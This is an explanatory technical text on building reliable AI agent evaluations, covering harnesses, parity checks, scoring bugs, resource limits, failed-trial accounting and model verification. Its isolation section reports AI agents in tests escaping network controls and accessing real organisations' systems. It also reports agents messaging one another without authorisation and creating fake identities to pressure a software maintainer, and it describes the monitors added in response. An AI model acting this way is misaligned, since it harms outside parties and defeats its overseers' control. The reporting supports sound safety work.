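**The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's harness**, which Kapoor and colleagues built at Princeton, requires the least work from a scaffold's developer, who only has to provide a Python function, `run(input)`, that takes the tasks and returns the answers. The scaffold runs in a separate environment from the benchmark, so the two can depend on conflicting versions of the same library. The harness tracks every call to a model and its cost, and it can run trials on the tester's computer, in a container or on hundreds of rented machines. However, Kapoor and colleagues also had to modify scaffolds that failed silently or accepted only certain models.

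These three programs mostly test finished models. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is for developers who test the same model again and again during training. It differs from Harbor in a few ways:

- It runs simple question-and-answer benchmarks directly, which is faster and cheaper, and starts a container only when a benchmark needs one.
- A benchmark with its own working code can keep it. A thin wrapper runs that code and stores the results in the same format as the others.
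- Developers give each variant of a test a name, such as one with no solved examples and one with three, without copying the benchmark.
- It lines up two versions of a model question by question, so the developer can see which answers changed.

Ai2 separates the definition of a test from the settings for running it (the "harness") and says that a task can run with or without tools without changing what it measures. Ai2's own example, which runs the same factual questions on a model alone and then with a search tool, casts doubt on this. The questions and scoring stay the same, but the first run tests what the model remembers and the second tests how well it searches, so the results need different names.

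| | Inspect | Harbor | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | olmo-eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a test | Dataset, solvers, scorer | Instruction, environment, tests, solution | Task data and scoring procedure | Questions, prompt format, scorer |
| Adding a scaffold | Write a solver or use a bridge to other frameworks | Write one integration | Provide one function | Choose it in the run settings |
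| Where trials run | Directly or in a sandbox | In a container | Locally, in a container or on rented machines | Directly, or in a container if needed |
| Best suited to | A mix of quizzes and agent tasks | Large collections of agent tasks | Comparing existing scaffolds | Versions of a model in training |

A tester who chooses Inspect can still use Harbor's benchmarks. A package called Inspect Harbor runs Harbor's tasks inside Inspect, so the tester can use Inspect's logs with them. The package adds another layer of translation, which needs the same checks as any adapter.

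### Checking an adapted benchmark

An adapter can run without errors and still change the test. Harbor's contributors first run the reference solution for every task, which should score 100%. Failures usually point to a fault in the benchmark or its environment:

- In SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, the grader silently rejected correct repairs whose files didn't end with a new line. Of the 731 reference solutions, 15 were invalid and 9 ran out of time.
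- GSO asks agents to speed up software. Only 89 of its 102 reference solutions passed, because running times vary and the other 13 weren't reliably faster than the original code.
- The scoring script for DA-Code, a data science benchmark, needed eleven corrections before its own correct answers passed.

A reference solution reveals when a grader is too strict, but not when it is too lenient. To check for leniency, a tester can submit an empty answer, which should score zero. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier audit of agent benchmarks that found tau-bench counted some empty responses as successes.

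Each adapter then goes through three stages of review. An automated reviewer checks the format, documentation and run of the reference solutions. One to three trained people check the translation and the environment. The team leader approves any difficult design decisions. These reviews have produced more than 10,000 comments.

The main statistical check is the parity experiment, which runs the same agent, model and settings on both the original benchmark and the Harbor version, usually three times each. If the $k$ runs on one side have a standard deviation of $s$, their average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$. For the gap between the two averages, the standard errors combine:

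$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{original}}^2+\text{SE}_{\text{Harbor}}^2}$$

An adapter passes if random variation could explain the gap. Shi and colleagues report both scores for 59 benchmarks, and in 56 of them the gap is 2 points or less. The table shows the three larger gaps and five other cases, with scores in per cent and standard errors after the ± sign.

| Benchmark | Tasks compared | Original | Harbor | Gap | SE of gap |
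|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS (open-ended programming) | 10 | 68.9 ± 11.5 | 53.4 ± 9.9 | −15.5 | 15.2 |
| PIXIU (financial text) | 435 | 90.1 ± 3.3 | 85.2 ± 6.4 | −4.9 | 7.2 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 304 | 40.3 ± 0.4 | 43.0 ± 1.4 | +2.7 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 499 | 56.3 ± 0.0 | 54.5 ± 0.7 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 87.9 ± 0.6 | 87.2 ± 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| SWE-smith (synthetic repairs) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not given |
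| GAIA2 (simulated apps) | 100 | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| MMAU (understanding audio) | 1,000 | 56.6 ± 0.8 | 56.6 ± 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The gap for SWE-bench Verified is about 2.6 times its standard error, which would normally suggest a real difference, but the original score appears to be a single figure from the official leaderboard, so its listed error of zero is too small. Across all 59 benchmarks, only two or three gaps reach twice their standard error, about as many as chance would produce. As a group, the adapters show no sign of systematically raising or lowering scores.

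That is weaker than showing that each adapter is faithful. For FrontierCS, a 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly −45 to +14 points, so the adapter could be badly wrong and still pass. A better rule would be to set a tolerance in advance, say 3 points, and pass an adapter only if the whole interval falls within it. GPQA-Diamond would pass, with an interval of about −2 to +0.6. CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, used only 10 of its 1,507 tasks in the parity check and would fail. Harbor's contributors checked several other benchmarks indirectly, by comparing the original with an older adapter and the older adapter with Harbor's. If each comparison can miss a 2-point gap, the two together can miss a 4-point gap.

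Even a perfect match between scores can be uninformative. On SWE-smith, Claude 3 Haiku solved none of the 100 tasks in either the original benchmark or the Harbor version. A Harbor grader that rejected every answer would have given the same result. A useful parity check requires a model that solves a fair share of the tasks.

GAIA2 and MMAU both matched exactly, yet human reviewers later found serious faults in their adapters. In GAIA2, events such as incoming messages are supposed to happen while the agent works. On all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review, the adapter never triggered the events the grader was waiting for. One agent worked for 36 hours without receiving a notification. The parity experiment missed the fault, probably because it used GAIA2's own agent, which connects to the simulation differently from products such as Claude Code. A parity result for one agent may not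 hold for the other 21.

MMAU's adapter turns the recordings into text, so agents can't hear a speaker's emotion or identify a voice, which some tasks require. Harbor's rules let contributors adjust a benchmark's inputs for parity if they make the same change to the original and the Harbor version. Such a change can't produce a gap between the two versions' scores, however much it alters the test. The same applies to the many benchmarks that originally had no agent, because contributors add one to a copy of the original code and compare that copy with the Harbor version. A match shows that the two agent versions agree, but doesn't make Harbor's scores comparable with published scores from models that answered directly.

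An adapter that matches the original benchmark also reproduces its faults. When Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. One SWE-bench Pro task tested for exact labels and log messages that its instructions never mentioned. Before trusting an adapter, a tester should therefore compare results task by task, use at least two agents, and read some of the failures.

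### What goes wrong in practice

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 19,638 reports that users of 57 test harnesses had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, up to January 6, 2026. The reports included faults, feature requests and questions. To choose the harnesses, the researchers began with 45 programs from a list maintained by the machine learning community, then searched GitHub for others with at least 500 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and activity in the past year.

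Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 377 reports by hand and used the results to refine the instructions for a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier then sorted the rest. It judged 16,560 reports relevant to running assessments and gave each a single main cause:

| Main cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| A needed feature doesn't exist | 24.3% |
| Missing or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
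| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or program state | 17.2% |
| Wrong results from scoring or averaging code | 8.3% |
| A change or outage in outside software or services | 7.6% |
| Settings missing, badly chosen or not passed on | 7.0% |
| Incompatible operating system, Python version or hardware | 5.2% |
| A basic design that blocks the needed change | 3.3% |
| Parts that disagree on formats or data types | 3.0% |
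| Mishandled memory, processors or connections | 2.9% |

More than 41% of the reports concern the stage where users connect models, datasets and graders, work that adapters are meant to reduce. At the scoring stage, wrong results are the most common cause, at 25.9%.

The classifier agreed well with the researchers (a kappa of 0.87 for causes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they had adjusted its instructions using the same hand-sorted reports, so it may be less accurate on new ones. Zhao and colleagues also counted reports without weighing their severity. People notice a missing feature because it stops their work, but a wrong score can go into a table unnoticed. Scoring errors are therefore probably more common than the 8.3% figure suggests, and they do more damage to a comparison than missing features do.

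One such error was in Hugging Face's library of metrics. Intersection over union measures how well the area a model marks in an image matches the correct area. If $TP$ is the number of correctly marked pixels, $FP$ the number wrongly marked and $FN$ the number missed, then:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\qquad\text{the code computed}\qquad\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Suppose a road covers 100 of an image's 400 pixels and a model marks the whole image as road. The correct score is 0.25, but the faulty code gives 1.0. The error favours models that mark too large an area, and it can change the ranking as well as the scores. The program ran normally, and the error was found only when a user checked its output against another implementation.

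Errors in the model interface can change a score by tens of points. In LM Evaluation Harness, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA through one model-serving program and 0.070 through another, because the two programs split text into tokens and ended answers in incompatible ways. A tester comparing two different models, each run through a different program, would have attributed most of that 54-point gap to the models.

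Zhao and colleagues recommend two kinds of test for scoring code. The first checks rules that must always hold, for example that replacing an answer with a perfect one never lowers the score. The second runs two independent implementations on the same answers so that developers can investigate any disagreement. Comparing implementations would have caught the error in intersection over union if the answers included an image where the model marked too much. The example rule would have missed it, because the faulty code also gives a perfect answer the highest possible score.

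### Version numbers and re-runs

Correcting a fault creates a new problem, since older models took the uncorrected test. Whether they need to take it again depends on what changed:

| Change | What to do for models already tested |
|---|---|
| Faster code or clearer documentation | Nothing, after confirming that a sample of old results stays the same |
| A corrected grader or answer key | Grade the saved answers again |
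| A broken item removed | Recalculate the scores without it |
| A corrected question or a new item | Run that item on every model |
| A new prompt, tool, time limit or scaffold version | Run the whole test again |
| Support for a new company's models | Nothing, if requests to the other models are unchanged |

Regrading saved answers works only if the agent never saw the grader's verdict during the trial. If it did, a different verdict might have changed its actions, so the trial has to be repeated. Every model also needs a new run if the prompt changes, as it did when a fix to RACE in LM Evaluation Harness restored the missing body of the question.

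A three-part version number can record this information. In a version number such as 2.1.3, a change to the first part would mean that old models must be rerun, a change to the second that their saved answers must be regraded, and a change to the third that scores are unaffected. Each test needs its own version number, because a fix to RACE doesn't affect GPQA. People forget to update version numbers, so an automatic check also helps. Harbor stores a checksum for each task, which is a short code calculated from the task's files that changes when they are edited.

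Recording a test's version isn't enough to reproduce a result, because the software around the test changes too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026), a library of ready-made tests for Inspect, reached version 0.30.0 on November 23. That version requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, so two people who install it months apart may get different versions of Inspect. Testers who want matching results need to record and reinstall the exact version of every component. Shi and colleagues did something similar when they used a single revision of Harbor's code for each study and recorded the version of each scaffold.

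Keeping a large collection of tests working takes continuous effort, even when nobody edits the tests. SciKnowEval, a test in Inspect Evals, can't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because the maintainers install one of its dependencies only on earlier versions. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains Inspect Evals, accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it, and the maintainers review the logs to judge how serious the fault is. People who write new tests can list them in a register that points to their own code. A team at Harbor periodically updates old adapters, the contributor guide and the automated reviewer's instructions together to keep them consistent.

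Few harnesses warn users when an update changes scores. Zhao and colleagues found automatic alerts for falling scores in only 8.8% of the programs they studied. A tester can build a simple alert by keeping a copy of one open model and running it on the same few hundred items after every update. Because the model's parameters never change, a shift larger than random error means something in the software or hardware has changed. The reference model should get about half the items right, so its score has room to rise or fall.

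Some old models can't be run again because their developers have withdrawn them. Testers can still use a corrected grader on the answers they saved from these models. If the prompt or tools change, however, a withdrawn model's score is valid only for the old version of the test, and a table that includes the score has to give the version next to it.

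## Running thousands of trials in parallel

The four-model comparison of software repair outlined earlier needs 11,880 trials. At half an hour each, they would take about 248 days to run one after another, but about 30 hours on 200 machines. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They cut the time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of rented virtual machines.

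At this scale, it is common for machines to fail to start, sandboxes to run out of memory, and companies to reject requests that arrive too fast. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its analysis of why trials failed had to exclude about 27% of all trials because of infrastructure faults.

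### Scheduling and rate limits

Companies that host models limit how many requests an account can send per minute. If one agent calls its model four times a minute, 200 agents make 800 calls a minute. The scheduler therefore has to cap the number of simultaneous trials for each company and for the tester's own machines. When a company rejects a request, the harness should wait and try again. Doubling the wait each time and adding a random delay keeps the agents from all retrying at once.

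In the first round of *MANGO Arena* (2026), a test in which language models run companies in a simulated supply chain, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to a model called Luna. The simulation treated each failed call as an order for nothing and logged it as a rule violation, so the models looked more erratic than they were. Luna's failures came from the tester's setup, which exceeded a limit of 20 requests a minute, and they stopped once the software stayed within it. Seven of DeepSeek's calls still failed in the second round because the model spent its whole allowance of 12,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer, which is a real weakness of the model under that token limit. The paper recommends separate counts for the agent's decisions and for cases where it never made one.

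The order of trials can also bias a comparison. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they haven't measured the effect. If a tester runs GPT-5.5 on Monday morning and Claude Opus 4.8 on Sunday night, the difference in scores includes any effect of traffic. It is better to run all four models at the same time, on 50 machines each, and spread the repeats over several days. A fault in the tester's machines then affects every model about equally, and each company receives 200 calls a minute instead of 800.

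Parallel runs are a poor way to measure speed. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the timings they report include delays from rate limits that an ordinary user wouldn't encounter. These delays can also use up a trial's time limit, so the harness should record how long each agent waits to retry rejected requests and not count that time toward the limit.

### Memory limits

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how the company enforced memory limits.

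Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Container software lets users set a guaranteed allocation, which it reserves in advance, and a hard limit, at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a trial. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

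To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks throughout. The pattern shows in three of the six:

| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
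| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but barely affected the score. Most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent had hit the limit while pursuing an approach that didn't work.

Beyond that point, the test became easier. Between the threefold limit and no limit, errors fell by 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every trial saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Apart from random error, the rest came from trials that would have finished with a wrong result under the tighter limit. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start resource-intensive processes and run demanding tests.

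One task, for example, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models first install the standard Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit it crashes the container before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. A common limit can therefore favour one model's habits over another's, as a common scaffold can. Anthropic found that the effect ran in the same direction in several of its own models, though its size varied. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Nobody has yet shown how often changing the memory limit would reverse a ranking.

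The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately for each task. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than random error. As with Harbor's parity checks, almost any limit would meet the second condition in a small experiment. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the recommendation means a hard limit of about three times the guarantee. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic used these settings for the score it published with Claude Opus 4.6, and ran each task 5 to 15 times in staggered batches. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on such benchmarks unless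 the testers have documented and matched their setups.

Buchanan and colleagues took a different approach when they repaired 28 of the 89 tasks to produce Terminal-Bench 2.1. Where a limit was too tight, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed. The reference solution then fits, but an agent that takes an approach that needs more memory can still run out. Other flaws in the environment also affect scores. The Chinese developer Z.ai raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.4% to 57.9% just by repairing the environment, for example by installing a program whose absence had crashed the agent.

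### Time limits

More than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. Each scaffold ran a different set of models, so these figures aren't a ranking of the scaffolds.

Buchanan and colleagues then extended the time limit to up to 32 times the original. At the original limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared with the extra time. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed, which may also explain part of the advantage that Shi and colleagues measured for it. Except with small models, few trials still timed out at the longest limit, so most of the unsolved tasks were beyond what the models and scaffolds could do.

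A customer who has to wait for the result may want a short time limit, while a regulator asking what a model can do needs a long one. In either case, the harness should grade whatever the agent has produced when time runs out, because 11.8% of the timed-out trials that Buchanan and colleagues graded had already succeeded.

### Counting failed trials

Suppose a model solves 70% of the trials it completes, but 6% of all its trials crash. If the tester counts crashes as wrong answers, the score is 0.94 × 70% = 65.8%. If the tester excludes them, it is 70%. Which is closer to the truth depends on how the crashed trials would have ended. If $f$ is the share that crashed, $q$ the success rate of completed trials and $r$ the success rate the crashed trials would have had, then:

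$$\text{true success rate}=(1-f)\,q+f\,r$$

| Crashed trials that would have succeeded | True success rate | Error if crashes count as wrong | Error if crashes are excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 0 | +4.2 points |
| 70%, as in completed trials | 70.0% | −4.2 points | 0 |
| All | 71.8% | −6.0 points | −1.8 points |

Anthropic's memory crashes resembled the case in the first row, so counting them as wrong was more accurate than leaving them out. A brief network outage is closer to the case in the second row because it hits good and bad attempts alike. Excluding the affected trials can still raise a score. An outage is about six times as likely to hit a three-hour trial as a half-hour one, and hard tasks tend to take longer, so hard tasks will make up a larger share of the excluded trials than of the rest.

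Crashes distort a comparison most when they affect one model more than another. If a second model also solves 70% of its completed trials but only 0.5% of its trials crash, counting crashes as wrong gives it 69.7%, almost 4 points more than the first model, even though the two are equally able.

Retrying avoids both errors if the cause was temporary. Epoch AI normally reruns failed items until no errors remain before it publishes a score. When it compared hosting companies, however, it allowed three retries and then counted the item as wrong, because it was also studying the hosts' reliability. Some failures persist after a retry. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the grading tests for five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out with both scaffolds, even after the researchers extended the limit to an hour. The researchers kept all five in the total as failures, which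 lowered both scores but hardly affected the comparison because the same tasks failed with both scaffolds.

Retrying too freely can hide a model's own failures. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests 23 combinations of model and scaffold on everyday digital work, discards attempts that time out or crash and tries again until one finishes cleanly. Suppose an agent finishes half of its attempts in time and succeeds in 80% of those. Its score would be 40% if timeouts counted as failures, but retrying until it finishes would raise that to 80%. EverydayBench allows 50 minutes for each turn, so timeouts may be rare, but when they happen, the rule favours slow agents.

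*InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage servers and networks, draws the line at the moment the agent starts work. If the environment fails to start, the trial begins again without a score. After that, every attempt counts, so an agent can't earn a second chance by breaking its own environment. If the damage is so bad that the grader can't run, the agent gets zero. This rule is easy to apply, but a model's host can also fail halfway through a trial. A fuller policy might be:

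| What went wrong | What to do |
|---|---|
| The sandbox or scaffold didn't start | Start again without a score |
| The model's host rejected or dropped a request | Repeat the request, then resume or restart the trial |
| The grader crashed | Run it again on the saved result |
| The agent broke its own sandbox | Grade what is left |
| The agent exceeded a stated limit on time, tokens or memory | Grade what is left |
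| The trial still fails after a fixed number of restarts | Report it as missing |

Memory is the most disputed case. Anthropic treated running out of memory as an infrastructure error, while *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, scores it as the agent's failure. Both choices make sense, because *Accelerate Bench* partly measures how efficiently agents use a computer, whereas Anthropic was dealing with containers that a momentary spike in memory use could kill. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the memory limit is part of the task and, if so, tell the agent what it is.

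Accelerate Bench also gives an unusually complete account of its runs. Its main results use 768 scored runs. Another 349 ended without a score, including 215 after repeated failures to reach a model and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled. A further 65 were usable but left out, because only the three most recent usable runs for each task counted, whatever their scores. A tester who chose which runs to count after seeing the scores could raise a model's result without improving the model.

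Automatic retries can also be dangerous. If the connection drops after an agent has sent a payment, repeating the request could send it twice. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) never automatically retries actions with consequences, even in its test environment. It also reports coverage, the number of scored trials divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, coverage was 99.47% (2,062 of 2,073 trials).

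Coverage shows how much missing trials could change a score. If a model solved 70% of the 477 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI used to test o3 and o4-mini, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. To compare it with another model, a tester should score both on the same 477 problems. Scaffolds can also differ in which tasks they can run. *TerminalWorld* (2026) found that other developers' scaffolds failed to install in some of its containers, while Terminus-2, which needs no installation, ran normally. Excluding only the failed trials would mean scoring the scaffolds on different sets of tasks.

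The environment can fail even when coverage is complete. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search transcripts from three benchmarks and found an environmental barrier, such as a crashed browser or missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so 40% is an upper estimate of the share of failures that the barriers caused.

### Isolation and the incidents of 2026

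Each trial needs a fresh sandbox so an agent can't find files left by an earlier one or slow another down by using up its memory. The sandbox must also protect everything outside it. In 2026, several organisations reported that models under test had affected real computer systems.

In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

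The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 trials. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. The review missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious.

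The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 trials. Nine of these involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Meta has also said its models reached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

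Six trials in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A tester running a few hundred trials would probably not see behaviour that rare, but a large programme should expect it. The rate also depends heavily on the setup, as AISI's rate of 10 in 122 shows. In all these cases, the models ran without some of the safeguards used in released products, because the testers wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

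Tasks that are impossible, or seem so, add to the risk. ExploitGym, the benchmark behind OpenAI's incident, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another. In some of AISI's trials, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope, though agents also misbehaved in trials with a correct prompt. Running a reference solution for every task, as Harbor's contributors do, is therefore a safety measure as well as a check on the grader.

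Poor isolation also makes the scores less reliable. In both OpenAI's and AISI's tests, agents left information that agents in other trials then used. Those trials were not independent, so a success in one might depend on work done in another, and the usual standard errors would be too small.

The organisations have since made several changes:

- **OpenAI** introduced stronger isolation for sandboxes and networks. It now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning in all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
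- **Anthropic** temporarily paused its cybersecurity tests and built a monitor that can block an action, end the trial and alert a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default they must keep the sandbox offline and check its configuration before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims that might be false.
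- **AISI** now requires a reason for granting internet access and is introducing monitoring that can stop a trial as it runs.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases in which Claude submitted a form or worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

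These protections make the test safer, but they also change it. OpenAI found that using its released product's scaffold and standing instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A tester who adds such instructions for one model has to add them for all. Monitoring also leaves some trials unfinished. If the monitor correctly stops an agent that has gone out of scope, the trial should count as a failure, and the tester should report how often this happened. A trial stopped by a false alarm should be rerun.

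### What a test loses without the internet

AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it and because the agents needed to download tools. An offline test may therefore underestimate what a model could help an attacker do. Offline agents can't look up documentation or install a package that the tester didn't provide, and a test of web research loses most of its purpose. Like tight memory limits, the lack of internet access may also affect some models more than others. A model that usually downloads existing tools will be more limited than one that writes its own.

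Testers can recover some of this realism by supplying local copies of software packages and saved web pages. AISI is building controls that allow only particular kinds of network access. Anthropic's rules still let outside testers request internet access for unreleased models if the testers and Anthropic can reliably detect and stop a trial that goes out of scope.

Working offline makes results easier to repeat and prevents agents from looking up answers. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired in Terminal-Bench, 12 had problems because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Two models tested on such a benchmark six months apart may get different tasks. Saved copies keep the tasks the same, but they gradually become less like the internet people use.

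An offline test is better for most comparisons between models because every model gets the same materials. A regulator who needs to know what a model can do with internet access can also run a smaller, closely monitored online test. Scores from the two tests need separate names, and so do a developer's results from before and after it cut off internet access.

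## Confirming which model answered

On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports detecting the switch from the endpoint's answers, and Together AI's public changelog confirms it. A test harness that still used the old name would have run without an error and recorded the new model's answers under that name.

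### What a model name leaves open

Some model names always point to the latest version, while others identify a snapshot, a version fixed by date or number. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact names used to test 16 models, and only Cohere's two include a date. An undated name may still refer to a fixed version, so a tester has to check the developer's documentation. OpenAI announced on July 29, 2026, that it had changed GPT-5.6 Sol after release, and the model kept its name.

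Even a true snapshot fixes only the model's parameters, and the host decides how to run them. Many hosts save money by storing the parameters at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which changes the answers slightly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed any optimisation that could affect the answers.

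The serving software can also have faults. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If such a fault made the affected answers 20 points less accurate, a benchmark score measured at the peak would be 3.2 points too low.

Hosts can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the tester doesn't see. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Its developer blamed them on rogue employees or a bad update. Some resellers may not provide the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. On two benchmarks, one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of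 OpenAI's own endpoints.

### One model through many hosts

Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through many hosting companies to measure how much the host affects scores. The models were gpt-oss-120b (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905. Epoch AI ran each combination four times and held everything but the host constant. All five models' scores varied by host, some more than others. With four runs on 198 items, the standard error is up to 1.5 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points between two hosts could be chance.

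The logs revealed several causes:

| Fault | Where Epoch AI saw it | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Host rejects requests as too frequent | Mainly GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, at six hosts including Fireworks and DeepInfra | Rate-limit errors |
| Empty or cut-off answers | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter | Answer ends well below the token limit |
| Lower token limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras | Many answers end at the same length |
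| Token limit too low for the model | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras, for gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning stops before an answer |
| No reply within 10 minutes | A few answers | Timeout errors |
| Model repeats itself until the limit | Rare | The same passage over and over |
| Reasoning setting lost on the way | gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, since mostly fixed | Same performance at every level |

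Epoch AI left out hosts whose limits were too low for a model. Errors such as rejected requests counted as wrong answers, so the score gaps between hosts exaggerate the differences in quality between their copies of the model. The gaps do reflect the results a tester would get by picking a host and trusting it.

Hosts served GLM-4.6, the newer model, noticeably worse than established ones such as Qwen3. Most of the rate limits also occurred with GLM-4.6, so part of the difference came from heavy demand. But Epoch AI has seen a similar pattern with other releases, where hosts start with faults and fix them over time. Testers are under the most pressure to publish in those first weeks. A test run on an outside host in the first week is worth repeating a month later.

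The developer's own endpoint can serve as a reference, but it often has weaker data security than outside hosts, so a tester with secret test items may prefer not to send them there. The tester can instead run a public benchmark on both endpoints and, if the scores match, send the secret items only to the outside host.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A tester looking for changes in a model needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,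 New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word.

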